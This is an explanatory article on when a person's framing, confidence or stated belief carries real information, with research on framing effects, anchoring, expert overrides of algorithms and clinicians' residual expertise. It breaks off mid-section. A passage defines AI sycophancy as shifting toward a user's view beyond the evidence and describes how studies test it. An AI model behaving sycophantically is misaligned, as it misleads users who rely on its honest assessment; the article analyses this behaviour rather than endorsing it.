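# When a human's framing carries information an AI should not discard

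## What information can a person's framing carry?

People rarely ask an AI system a bare question. They also mention what they already suspect, sound sure or unsure, include some facts and leave out others, and choose one wording over another. All of this is the question's *framing*. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, receives the framing in the same text as the question, and its answer can change with it. A model that follows its users' opinions will repeat their mistakes, but ignoring those opinions would discard any information the users have that the model lacks.

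Suppose an emergency doctor gives an AI a patient's chart with age, heart rate, oxygen level, blood results and past admissions. Below the chart the doctor types, "I think this is a pulmonary embolism" (a blockage in a lung artery, usually a blood clot). How much should the doctor's opinion change the AI's answer?

The information in a doctor's framing depends on how the doctor came to type it. The doctor may have seen that the patient's left calf was swollen, or heard the patient mention a long flight that nobody wrote down. Neither fact is in the chart, which is *structured data*, the recorded features that a predictive model receives. Both are examples of *private information*, which is information with predictive value that the person has and the model lacks.

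Perhaps the doctor saw nothing beyond the chart but read it better than the AI does. Years of emergency work can teach someone to worry about a fast heart rate when the chest X-ray is clear. In that case, the doctor's sentence is useful even though it adds no new facts. A belief that rests on private information, or on a better reading of shared information, is an *informative prior*. It is "prior" because the doctor held it before the AI answered.

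The doctor might instead have been guessing. If a colleague missed an embolism last week, the doctor may have typed that diagnosis because it was the first to come to mind. In that case the sentence adds no information beyond what is in the chart, and an AI has no good reason to shift towards it.

An AI that sees only these seven words can't tell which of these histories led to them. The best it can do is give the sentence the weight it deserves on average across the doctors who type it. That weight is greater if most of them have examined the patient carefully than if most are guessing.

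### Conclusions, confidence, facts and wording

A person's framing can carry information in at least four ways. The most obvious is a *stated belief*, which is the person's own answer or leaning, given with or without reasons, such as "I think this is a pulmonary embolism."

A person's framing can convey how confident they are. "This is almost certainly an embolism" and "Could this be an embolism?" name the same diagnosis with different confidence. The difference helps the AI only if doctors who sound certain are right more often than doctors who sound doubtful. If a doctor sounds certain about everything, the tone carries no information, and an AI dealing with that doctor for the first time has no track record to check it against.

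A person's choice of facts also carries information. Suppose a doctor describing a patient offers no diagnosis and writes only, "She flew back from Singapore on Tuesday." The flight is evidence for a clot because sitting still for long periods makes clots more likely. The doctor also chose to mention the flight rather than many other facts about her, which suggests the doctor has a clot in mind. If the doctor suspects a clot and has looked at her legs, the lack of any mention of swelling means there probably was none. But a doctor who already favours embolism may list the facts that fit and forget the rest. An AI that treats five such facts as if they were drawn at random from the patient's history will be far too confident in that diagnosis.

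Finally, experiments suggest that a person's choice between logically equivalent descriptions is more than a matter of style. For example, a person could say "two of the eight warning signs are present" or "six of the eight warning signs are absent", and each statement is true exactly when the other is.

### Half full and half empty

Psychologists first took an interest in equivalent descriptions as a source of error. They call it a "framing effect" when two descriptions of the same thing lead people to different decisions, which is a narrower use of the word than the one above. In standard examples given by Sher and McKenzie in *Framing effects and rationality*, people rate ground beef more highly as "75% lean" than as "25% fat", and accept a treatment more readily when they hear its survival rate than its mortality rate. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who made such effects famous, argued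 that any theory of rational choice must require the same decision under equivalent descriptions. On this view, people who rate the beef differently are making a mistake. Caamaño-Alegre (2021), in *On glasses half full or half empty*, describes this as still the prevalent view.

In *What a Speaker's Choice of Frame Reveals* (2003), Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson studied what makes a speaker pick one description over the other. They had people describe a four-ounce cup with water up to the two-ounce line. If the cup had started out empty, 88% called it half full, and if it had started out full, 69% called it half empty, according to *Is the glass half full or half empty?* (2018), a post about the study on the blog Joyful Public Speaking. Speakers tend to name whatever has increased relative to a reference point, such as the cup's earlier state.

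McKenzie and Nelson then tested listeners. Participants read about Mary, who leaves her kitchen and comes back to find that the contents of her glass have changed. Mary describes the glass, and the participants say whether it was full or empty before. Fisher (2020), in *Meaning and framing*, gives the share who answered "full":

| What the glass holds now | Mary describes how full it is | Mary describes how empty it is |
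|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 35% | 94% |
| One half | 50% | 80% |
| Three quarters | 56% | 79% |

In every row, the two wordings describe the same amount of water, but the "empty" wording led more people to think the glass had been full. The gap in the bottom row is the smallest and was not statistically significant.

The speakers' figures allow a rough estimate of how much listeners should have inferred. If full and empty starts are equally common, a cup that someone calls half empty started out full about 85% of the time (69 out of every 69 + 12), and a cup that someone calls half full started out empty about 74% of the time (88 out of every 88 + 31). In the experiment, 80% of listeners drew the right conclusion from "half empty", but only 50% did from "half full", which is no better than chance. The comparison is loose, because the share of listeners who draw a conclusion is not the same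 as the probability that it is true. Still, listeners don't seem to have read too much into the wording, and if anything they missed some of the information in "half full". Fisher suggests that "empty" conveys more because it is the less usual word of the pair, and it makes sense that a departure from the default wording would be more informative.

The question about Mary's glass may invite people to hunt for a hidden meaning, so Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, ran the experiment with real water. Each participant got one full glass and one empty glass. "Just to get things started", the experimenter asked them to pour water from one into the other and set either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on a marked square. People who heard "half-empty" more often put down the glass that had been full. The same happened with quarters and three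 quarters, and questionnaires afterwards showed that the participants had no idea what the experiment was about.

In another experiment, the same researchers found that speakers' wording also reflected their expectations when they described dice rolls. People rolled a six-sided die six times and reported the result. Some dice had one black side and five white, others the reverse, and the researchers had secretly weighted them. When black and white each came up three times, 83% of people whose die had one black side reported the number of blacks, compared with 36% of those whose die had five. Three blacks is more than people would expect from the first die and fewer than they would expect from the second.

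Wording can also reveal a speaker's general opinion. When Sher and McKenzie asked people to describe a research team to a supervisor, they were much more likely to give the "success" rate of a brilliant team than of a hopeless one, though the two teams had succeeded equally often. *Focus, Polarity and Framing Effects*, a University of Glasgow thesis, describes a similar result from Teigen and Karevold (2005). Speakers who believed that a team was ahead of schedule preferred to say how much work it had done, while those who believed it was behind preferred to say how much was left. Listeners inferred from the wording whether the team was ahead or behind.

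A speaker's choice of words reveals something about what they know or think, whether or not they intend it to. Sher and McKenzie call this *information leakage*.

### Can it be rational to respond to a frame?

Their argument that it can is short. Call the two equivalent descriptions A and B, and let C be some background condition, for instance that a treatment's death rate is unusually high. Suppose speakers are more likely to choose A when C holds than when it doesn't:

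P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C)

With two descriptions to choose from, it follows from Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for revising a belief on new evidence, that

P(C | "A") > P(C | "B")

A fact can be more probable when a speaker chooses one framing than when they choose another. If that fact matters to the decision, a listener who reacts differently to the two framings is using evidence. For example, suppose a patient doesn't know what death rate is normal. If the surgeon says "20% mortality" when they could have said "80% survival", the patient has some reason to suspect that 20% is high.

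Even when A and B are logically equivalent, a listener can learn something from the speaker's choice to say one rather than the other. Anything that follows from A also follows from B, but "the speaker said A" is not equivalent to "the speaker said B". Sher and McKenzie propose a stricter standard, *information equivalence*, which two frames meet only if the speaker's choice between them supports no inference that bears on the decision. Responding differently to two frames is irrational only when they meet that standard.

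If this account is right, the people who are best at reading implied meaning should show the strongest framing effects. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, in two experiments with 1,593 people. In the first, participants read a report that girls and boys do equally well at maths. One version said that girls did "just as well as" boys, which implies that boys are the standard, and the other reversed the order. Participants then had to choose which group has more natural skill. Those who were better at picking up such implications on a separate test were more likely to choose the group presented as the standard. This is evidence against the idea that framing effects come from careless reading.

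The experiment also shows a limit of the argument, which is that framing may reveal only what the speaker believes. A journalist who writes that girls are just as good as boys at math may well reveal a belief that boys are naturally better. Readers who detect that belief have learned something about the journalist but nothing about mathematical ability. Fisher makes the point in general terms. Strictly, a hearer can infer from "half full" only that the speaker *believes* the glass is relatively full, and must trust the speaker's reliability to conclude that it is. Similarly, "two of the eight signs are present" may reveal that the doctor is worried, but the AI still has to decide how much weight to give that worry.

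People can detect a belief without adopting it. In the first of the two experiments, participants who named the "just as well as" sentences as an influence on their judgement were less affected by the wording. Among them, 51% judged boys more skilled when the wording favoured boys and 29% when it favoured girls, compared with 77% and 35% among the rest. Across the two experiments, recognising the influence weakened the effect when the sentences invoked a stereotype that participants could discount, as with girls and boys, but not when they compared groups without one, such as people from Montana and Wyoming.

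It is unsettled how many framing effects the information leakage account explains. The account is strongest when two descriptions give the same proportion, such as percent lean and percent fat. Sher and McKenzie's encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects* leaves open whether it also explains choices between a sure outcome and a gamble. Caamaño-Alegre reviews the finding that the framing effect disappears when people see both descriptions together. Information leakage predicts this, because a speaker who gives both descriptions reveals no preference. But a theory that people just overlook the side that isn't mentioned would predict it too, because showing both descriptions draws attention to that side.

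### A number from a wheel

People can also respond to a number that carries no information about the question. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, in front of their participants. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then asked participants to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw 10 and 45 in the group that saw 65.

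Mary chose her words because of something she knew about the glass. The number on the wheel had nothing to do with Africa, and the participants had watched the wheel spin, so the number deserved no weight. The entire difference between the estimates of 25 and 45 is therefore *anchoring*, a shift of judgement towards a value or answer already presented, beyond what its worth as evidence justifies.

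A buyer who doesn't know the area should let a house's asking price affect their estimate of its value, because the seller knows about the damp in the cellar and what the neighbours got last spring. But the seller also wants money and may have added a tenth to the price, and the buyer may move closer to the asking price than even an honest one would justify. In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (1987), Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale showed estate agents the same house with different listing prices, and the agents' valuations rose and fell with the price. This is a less clear case of anchoring than one that uses a random number, though researchers often cite it as a clear example of anchoring in experts. The agents didn't know that the researchers had made the prices up, and listing prices do tell them something in their normal work. The experiment shows that the agents used the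 price, but it is harder to say whether they used it too much.

The doctor's sentence is much more like the asking price than the wheel. Suppose the AI would put the chance of an embolism at 20% from the chart alone and at 60% after reading the sentence. If the past accuracy of doctors who write such things would justify a move only to 40%, then half of the shift is *warranted updating*, a revision as large as the evidence available at the time justifies, and the other half is anchoring. Someone who sees only the jump from 20% to 60% can't tell how much of it was warranted.

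### Agreement and sycophancy

*Sycophancy*, as used here, means moving towards a user's belief or wish by more than the evidence justifies. Researchers define it in different ways. For *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts. Some 94% of the experts agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they disagreed substantially about which behaviours qualify. The papers apply the word to flattery and comforting language as well as to giving way on facts. The definition here is close to one that Ye and colleagues credit to Atwell and colleagues (2025), in which sycophancy is a larger shift towards the user's position than a rational agent using Bayes' rule would make on the same evidence.

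By that definition, an AI that answers "yes, probably an embolism" is not necessarily being sycophantic. It might have reached the same answer from the chart alone, or it might have given the doctor's opinion the weight it deserved.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue for judging a model's revision by the support the model had when it answered, because good evidence can point to a wrong answer and a baseless claim can happen to be true. If the doctor reports a swollen calf, the AI is right to take embolism more seriously, even if the patient's scan later shows pneumonia. If the doctor is guessing and the AI drops a well-supported diagnosis to agree, the AI is being sycophantic, even if the guess turns out to be correct.

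Sycophancy is hard to measure because a user's stated belief can be evidence about the right answer. Of the 70 papers that Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 study models that contradict a correct answer to agree with a user's error, which makes this the most common subject. Researchers often plant the error themselves. Shapira and colleagues, for example, attach to each question the wrong answer that another model rates most plausible. The planted belief is uninformative, but the model has no way of knowing that, and real users who state a belief are sometimes right. If the model's answer shifts in such a test, it gives the user's word some weight. To show that it gives too much, one also needs to know how reliable such users normally are. A model that drops a well-supported answer because a stranger merely asserts otherwise is probably giving the user's word too much weight. This is much less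 clear when the user is an experienced doctor who has just left the patient's bedside.

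## Do experts improve on a statistical rule when they override it?

When experts and formulas predict the same outcomes, the formulas usually get as many right as the experts, or more. Researchers have been making these comparisons for about a century to test assumptions such as that an experienced doctor who has just seen a patient is likely to know something an AI doesn't.

The early formulas were very simple. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 people paroled from Illinois prisons. He counted how many of 21 facts about each prisoner, such as age, type of crime and number of previous offences, were in the prisoner's favour. Three prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided. Grove and Meehl (1996),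 in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe this as the earliest such comparison they know of.

In 1943 Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that predicted first-year grades from two numbers, an aptitude test score and the student's high school record. The counsellors had both numbers, along with personality and interest tests, an eight-page form about the student's home and hobbies, and an interview. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, but were worse than it at predicting men's.

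The psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 of these studies in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). "Clinical" prediction means that a person weighs the evidence in their head, and "statistical" prediction means that a fixed rule combines it. Grove and Meehl later judged that the rule had done at least as well as the people in every study. The book alarmed many clinicians and prompted many new comparisons, most of which had similar results.

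### Sixty-four wins and sixty-four draws

By 1996 there were far more studies, and Grove and Meehl report on 136 of them, in areas including medical diagnosis, success in training, parole violations and bankruptcy. For each study they converted the median difference in accuracy between the experts and the formulas to a common scale, and they called the two roughly equal if the difference was smaller than 0.1. The formulas were more accurate in 64 studies, the experts were more accurate in 8, and the two were roughly equal in the other 64.

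"Roughly equal" includes a fairly wide range of results. A difference of 0.1 is about the gap between being right 50% and 60% of the time, so a formula that scored 58% against an expert's 50% would count as a draw. Grove and Meehl admit that the cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), the full report of the same analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, puts the formulas about 10% ahead on average. Formulas won by a substantial margin in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the method of analysis.

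Missing data doesn't explain these results. Grove and Meehl included a study only if both sides had the same information or one side had everything the other had and more. The expert had more information than the formula in most of the studies and never had less. Experience and professional training made little difference to how well the experts did. The 8 studies that experts won had nothing obvious in common, and Grove and Meehl suspect that the experts won them through a mixture of luck and additional information.

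Some readers doubt the underlying studies. The forum post *Statistical Prediction Rules Out-Perform Expert Human Judgments* presented this literature as settled, and a commenter checked one of its examples, a formula for the price of Bordeaux wines. The formula's inventor had predicted that 1986 would be the worst vintage of the 1980s, but in the auction prices the commenter looked up, it was often the second or third best. The commenter also suspected that researchers don't publish studies in which their formula loses. That worry is reasonable, but the experts would need 56 unpublished wins just to equal the formulas' total in Grove and Meehl's count.

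### The broken leg

Meehl also gave the best-known argument for overruling a formula. Suppose a formula predicts with 84% probability that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday night. You then learn that the professor broke a thigh bone a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Nobody should stick with 84%. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are rare, but there are many kinds of rare fact, and together they could affect a good number of cases.

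Grove and Meehl think people take this example much too far. When an expert and a formula agree, they are right or wrong together, so only the cases where they disagree can show which is more accurate. If experts were usually right when they departed from the formula, they would win overall, but they don't. This implies that departures hurt more often than they helped in the 64 studies that the formula won, and only that they helped about as often as they hurt in the 64 draws.

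The hip cast is an unusually good reason to depart from a formula, because anyone can see it and knows how it affects a person's plans. A recruiter who thinks an applicant seemed evasive in an interview has a weaker reason, since the recruiter may have misread the applicant, and evasive people may do the job well. People also tend to remember the times when they would have corrected a formula's mistake and forget the times when they would have changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

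*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, a paper in *Management Science*, hypothesizes that people also go wrong by averaging their own prediction with the algorithm's using the same weights every time, whether or not they have information the algorithm lacks. Say an algorithm forecasts sales of 100 units, a manager expects 140, and the manager settles on 120. That is probably too low if the manager knows about a big promotion next week, but if the manager has only a hunch, there was no good reason to leave 100. If this is right, people depart from the algorithm too often, and they don't depart far enough when they do have information it lacks.

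### When people can overrule the recommendation

In most of Meehl's comparisons, the expert and the formula worked separately. In many workplaces today, a person sees the model's recommendation and then either follows it or *overrides* it with their own decision. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a laboratory study by Green and Chen (2019) in which people who saw an algorithm's recommendations predicted better than people who didn't, but still much worse than the algorithm.

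In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had tested whether broken-leg overrides improve on the rule. Economists have since examined overrides in firms and courts, though they usually can't see the reason for each one. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that recruit for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call centre work. The firms had introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Turnover was high, with the median worker leaving after 99 days, and new workers stayed about 25% longer once a site had the test. Managers could still hire whomever they liked, and they often chose a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red over either.

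The researchers compared 445 managers by how often they made such exceptions, as a share of the exceptions their applicant pools allowed. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, the stays of the people they hired were 6% to 7% shorter. In the firms that recorded output per hour, the researchers found no sign that these people made up for it by working faster. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something good about an applicant, those who made more exceptions should have made better hires.

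The study was observational, and the researchers couldn't see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where green applicants turned the job down. But the result held in groups of applicants that had enough greens to fill every vacancy. The researchers also looked at people whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. Greens who had lost out to a red applicant stayed 14% longer than the red who was hired first, and yellows who had lost out to a red stayed 12% longer. Greens who had lost out to a yellow stayed 4% longer, but that estimate is too noisy to rely on.

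Bail decisions are harder to study. A judge has to predict whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested again before trial, but researchers can check that prediction only for defendants the judge releases. If the judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, they can't tell which decision was right.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way around this in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. The court there assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the judges saw similar defendants. For the defendants below a given risk score, some judges released nearly all of them. The researchers used the trend across judges to estimate how much misconduct there would be if a judge released every one. This told them how the algorithm would have done at any release rate, and they could then compute, for each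 judge:

effect of overrides = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

The comparison has to hold the release rate fixed. Otherwise a lenient judge would look worse than a strict one even if both were equally good at telling risky defendants from safe ones.

The data covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. On average, their overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by flipping a coin to decide whom to override.

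A better outcome after an override doesn't always mean the human predicted better. In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) studied parole officers in Georgia who could choose stricter supervision than an algorithm recommended. Among cases near the algorithm's cut-offs, 55% of people whose officer chose stricter supervision were arrested again within three years, compared with 62% of those whose officer followed the algorithm. The officers may have spotted risks the algorithm missed, but stricter supervision might have reduced arrests for anyone, including people the officers picked for bad reasons.

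A firm can test overrides more directly by blocking some of them. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues did this at the online fashion retailer Zalando, where staff could change prices set by an algorithm. Their first field experiment suggests that these changes can hurt the firm's commercial results. Blocking them looked most worthwhile for products on which the researchers expected the algorithm to do particularly well.

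### The judges who beat the algorithm

The other 10% of the bail judges, about six people, did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. Angelova and colleagues adjusted that share for sampling error, but their estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify those six reliably. *Man and machine* treats the finding as suggestive because there were so few judges.

The better judges were about as experienced as the others and overrode the algorithm about as often, for defendants who looked similar in the data it used. The difference seems to lie in how they used information the algorithm didn't score. The algorithm scored things like age, criminal record and pending charges. The report judges saw also described the alleged offence in detail and might mention that the defendant was homeless or showed signs of mental illness. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance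 to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse judges gave more to demographic factors such as race.

The worse judges were also more easily swayed by events that had little to do with the case. After hearing that one defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, they became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants. This didn't lower the misconduct rates among their defendants.

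The judges usually decided from the report, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. So the best judges' private information was mostly written down, in parts of the report that the algorithm didn't use. A language model that could read the whole report would have much of that information too. It would not have what the emergency doctor knew after noticing a swollen calf and not recording it.

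### Large corrections and small ones

The most favourable evidence on overrides comes from sales forecasting. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) draws on more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies, where software produced a first forecast for each product and planners could then adjust it. In three of the four companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones.

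An earlier working paper by the same team, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), gives the share of adjustments that at least went in the right direction. A "large" adjustment is one above the median size for that company and direction.

| Adjustment | Three manufacturers | One retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Small, upwards | 55% | 36% |
| Large, upwards | 74% | 61% |
| Small, downwards | 63% | 77% |
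| Large, downwards | 79% | 82% |

The researchers' explanation is that planners make large changes only when they have solid information, such as news of a coming promotion. Small changes are more often tinkering, which people in experiments do even when they have no extra information. A planned promotion is about as close as ordinary business gets to a broken-leg case, since the planner knows it is coming and roughly what promotions do.

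Even good information can lead to a bad forecast. About a third of upward adjustments were in the right direction but too large. At the retailer, upward adjustments raised the median error from 21% to 43%. The researchers attributed this to optimism.

Some of the planners' success may also be due to weak software. At the retailer, assuming that next week's sales would equal this week's was more accurate than both the software's forecast and the planners' final forecast. It is easier to improve on a poor formula than on a good one. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at another large retailer, fits this pattern. Managers there improved forecasts by overriding selectively when past data were scarce or conditions were uncertain, but they could make forecasts worse when stakeholders pressured them.

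### Regular environments and prompt feedback

Daniel Kahneman shared Meehl's doubts about expert judgement. The psychologist Gary Klein admired it, having studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that they would trust an expert's intuition when two conditions were met. The environment must be regular enough that cues the expert can notice reliably go with particular outcomes, and the expert must have had plenty of practice with prompt, clear feedback. An expert's confidence is a poor substitute for these conditions, because people can feel sure of themselves when neither holds.

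The recruiters do badly on both counts. Even the test, which did help, picked up only a weak pattern. Among hired workers who had since left, greens had stayed 12 days longer than yellows. Hoffman and colleagues note that these recruiters generally don't supervise the people they hire, so they have little chance to learn from their mistakes.

Bail judges get slow, one-sided feedback. They may hear about a defendant they released who then committed a crime, but they can't find out whether a defendant they detained would have behaved well. Flawed feedback can even strengthen a bad intuition. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling their tongues. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true.

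The two conditions don't explain why six or so judges beat the algorithm, since those judges worked in the same court as everyone else and got the same feedback. The conditions describe a job, and people differ in how much they learn from the same job.

Sales planners have the best feedback of the three groups and the best record, as Kahneman and Klein would expect. They learn the true figure within a week or a month, and large recent errors may come up at their forecasting meetings. But the retailer's planners got their results weekly, while the manufacturers' planners got theirs monthly, and the retailer's upward adjustments did the most damage. Prompt feedback doesn't help if people ignore it, as in an experiment by Lim and O'Connor (1995), cited by Fildes and colleagues, where people kept adjusting forecasts while a display showed them that the adjustments were reducing accuracy and costing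 them money.

The way feedback is presented may affect how often managers override a tool. In a study at the fashion retailer Zara, managers received easier-to-interpret feedback on their actual revenue. Those who had overridden the pricing tool most often then followed it more, according to IESE Business School.

An override only has to be better than the recommendation it replaces, so its value also depends on how good the formula is. Kahneman and Klein ask a different question, which is whether an intuition deserves trust. When a product is brand-new and the formula has no sales history to work from, even a planner's poor guess may be better than the formula's forecast.

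By these standards, the emergency doctor is better placed than a recruiter or a bail judge, because a scan can often confirm or rule out an embolism within hours. The doctor still learns less about patients nobody thought to scan.

### Losing to a formula that knows less

Grove and Meehl concede that their case against overrides leaves open whether experts are usually right when they depart from a formula because of a broken leg. Experts often depart from it for another reason: they give the same facts the wrong weights, or weigh them differently from one case to the next. These departures might outnumber the broken-leg ones and lower the experts' overall accuracy, even if the broken-leg departures are right more often than not.

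Suppose an expert and a formula each make 100 yes-or-no predictions and disagree on 30. In 5 of the 30, the expert has spotted a real broken leg and is right every time. In the other 25, the expert is right 8 times. The expert is then right in 13 of the disagreements and the formula in 17, so anyone who had to follow one of them throughout should follow the formula. Following the expert in those 5 cases and the formula in the other 25 would give 22 correct predictions, but it is hard to know which 5 they are. Grove and Meehl suggest that if research confirmed this, experts should learn to override rarely and only for very clear reasons.

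In 1941, Wittman published a study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia that compared two ways of predicting how well 343 patients would do. A scale that combined 30 ratings of each patient put about 81% of them in the right one of five categories, while psychiatric staff got about 45% right. But many of the ratings were judgements of the kind psychiatrists make, such as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. Since the more accurate method also relied on clinical judgement, the result suggests that clinicians were better at noticing things about patients than at combining what they noticed into a forecast.

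Comparing an expert's accuracy with a formula's shows which answer to prefer if you can have only one. But an AI that receives both a patient's chart and a doctor's opinion can use both, so it matters whether the opinion contains *residual expertise*, meaning predictive information that the model's data don't already provide. Doctors who predict less accurately than the AI may still have this expertise, and researchers can look for it by adding the doctors' judgement to the model's inputs.

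## Where has expert judgement added information that the data lacked?

Researchers in medicine and forecasting have looked for residual expertise by comparing a model's accuracy with and without the human judgement.

### Doctors' and nurses' estimates of survival

An early example is SUPPORT, a study of seriously ill adults in five American teaching hospitals. *The SUPPORT Prognostic Model* (Knaus, Harrell and colleagues, 1995) describes a formula, built from data on 4,301 patients, for estimating the chance of surviving 180 days. Its inputs were diagnosis, age, time already spent in hospital, neurological function, any cancer and 11 physiological measurements. The researchers then tested the formula on about 4,000 other patients and asked those patients' doctors for their own estimates.

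They scored the forecasts by AUC, the probability that, in a random pair of one patient who survived and one who died, the forecast gave the survivor the better chance. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect forecast scores 1. The formula scored 0.78, the doctors did about equally well, and the two combined scored 0.82. The formula therefore put 22 of every 100 such pairs in the wrong order, and adding the doctors' estimates cut that to 18.

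Comparing the doctors with the formula would have shown a tie and missed this gain. But we can't tell from the gain what the doctors knew. The formula had only 16 inputs, so some of what the doctors added may have been in the patient's chart. Doctors can also affect who survives. If a doctor who expects a patient to die advises against life support, the patient becomes more likely to die, and the doctor's estimate looks better informed than it was.

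More recent studies in intensive care have found much the same. Boeck, Pargger and colleagues (2023), in *Subjective and objective survival prediction in mechanically ventilated critically ill patients*, followed 961 patients on ventilators in Austria, France and Switzerland. For each patient, a nurse, a junior doctor and a senior doctor rated the chance of surviving 28 days on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers also built several models from 62 objective markers. Those that used all of the markers had AUCs of 0.67 to 0.72 on new patients, compared with 0.74 for the nurses, 0.78 for the junior doctors and 0.75 for the senior doctors.

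The staff could see all the markers the models used except three new blood tests, which the laboratory ran only at the end of the study. So they either read those markers better than the models did or noticed something at the bedside that wasn't among them.

The staff's estimates were also far too pessimistic. When they put the chance of survival below 60%, the real survival rate was about 20 percentage points higher, so a patient given a 30% chance had about a 50% chance. They were good at judging which patients were in more danger but bad at judging how much. A model can correct for this if it has enough past estimates to learn from. Combining the staff's estimates with objective measures reduced the overestimation of death and separated survivors from non-survivors better.

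Another intensive care study, *Assessing and combining repeated prognosis of physicians and temporal models*, compared doctors' and models' forecasts over successive days. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.71 to 0.74, the doctors' from 0.78 to 0.79, and those of the two combined from 0.80 to 0.83. Nobody had yet tested the combined model extensively in other hospitals.

The American Hospital Association's *Study looks at ability of physicians, nurses to predict outcomes* summarises research on 303 patients in five intensive care units. Adding doctors' and nurses' predictions to a model improved its forecasts of death and of whether patients would return to where they had lived before. Both groups were more accurate when they felt confident, so their confidence was informative too. This is compatible with Kahneman and Klein's warning about confidence, because people can be overconfident and still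 be right more often when they feel sure.

### Gut feelings about sick children

Doctors sometimes have a feeling that something is wrong but can't say why. Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues studied this among family doctors and community paediatricians in Flanders in *Clinicians’ gut feeling about serious infections in children* (2012). For each of 3,890 children, the doctor recorded whether the illness seemed serious from the history and examination, and separately whether they had a gut feeling that something was wrong.

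The doctors judged 3,369 of the children not to be seriously ill. Six of these later went into hospital with a serious infection. The doctor had had a gut feeling about two of the six, and about 44 of the 3,363 who turned out to be fine. The *likelihood ratio* says how much more probable a report is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here it is

(2 ÷ 6) ÷ (44 ÷ 3,363) ≈ 25.5

Among children whom doctors had judged not seriously ill, the risk of serious infection rose from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 23 when the doctor had an unexplained gut feeling. Still, 22 of every 23 gut feelings were false alarms, because serious infections are rare.

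The estimate depends on very few children. If the doctors had had a gut feeling about one of the six instead of two, the likelihood ratio would have been about 13. The 95% confidence interval runs from 7.9 to 82, so the value of the feeling is very uncertain, though even a ratio of 7.9 would make it useful.

Much of the information seems to have come from the parents. A child's drowsiness, breathing, weight loss and convulsions all made doctors more likely to have a gut feeling, but so did a parent's concern that this illness was unlike any the child had had before. A doctor who has just met the child has to rely on the parents to know how the child usually behaves when ill. In those cases, the doctor's gut feeling reflects information that only the parents had.

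The main weakness here is that Van den Bruel and colleagues compared the gut feeling with the same doctor's overall verdict of "serious" or "not serious". They didn't test whether the gut feeling added anything to a formula that used all the recorded signs.

In *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues (2018) followed 8,394 children who saw a doctor or nurse in England with a cough and a respiratory infection. Of the children who gave the clinician a gut feeling that something was wrong, 1.8% went into hospital in the next 30 days, compared with 0.7% of the others, so their odds of admission were about 2.5 times as high. When the researchers adjusted for recorded facts such as age, asthma, vomiting, temperature and wheezing, the odds ratio fell to 1.11, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Clinicians were nevertheless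 much more likely to prescribe antibiotics when they had the feeling, even after similar adjustments.

The two studies measured slightly different things. The English clinicians reported a gut feeling about 20% of the children, so many of them probably meant only that the child was ill. Turnbull and colleagues also looked at gut feelings about children whose illness seemed mild, which is closer to the Flemish definition, and still found no clear link with admission. But only 78 children in the whole study went into hospital, so they could have missed a modest effect. They also didn't record whether parents thought the illness was different from earlier ones, which was one of the strongest triggers in Flanders.

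A smaller study in an emergency department, *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, found that a sense of alarm didn't significantly predict serious bacterial infection, though a sense of reassurance helped rule it out. The evidence for gut feelings is much weaker than the figure of 25.5 suggests. The English clinicians had to fill in a detailed form about the child's symptoms before they reported their gut feeling, and the form may have captured most of what prompted that feeling.

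### What doctors and nurses reveal by what they do

Clinicians also leave traces of their judgement in a patient's record even when they state no opinion. A doctor who orders a blood test at four in the morning is probably worried, and the time of the order stays in the record whatever the result.

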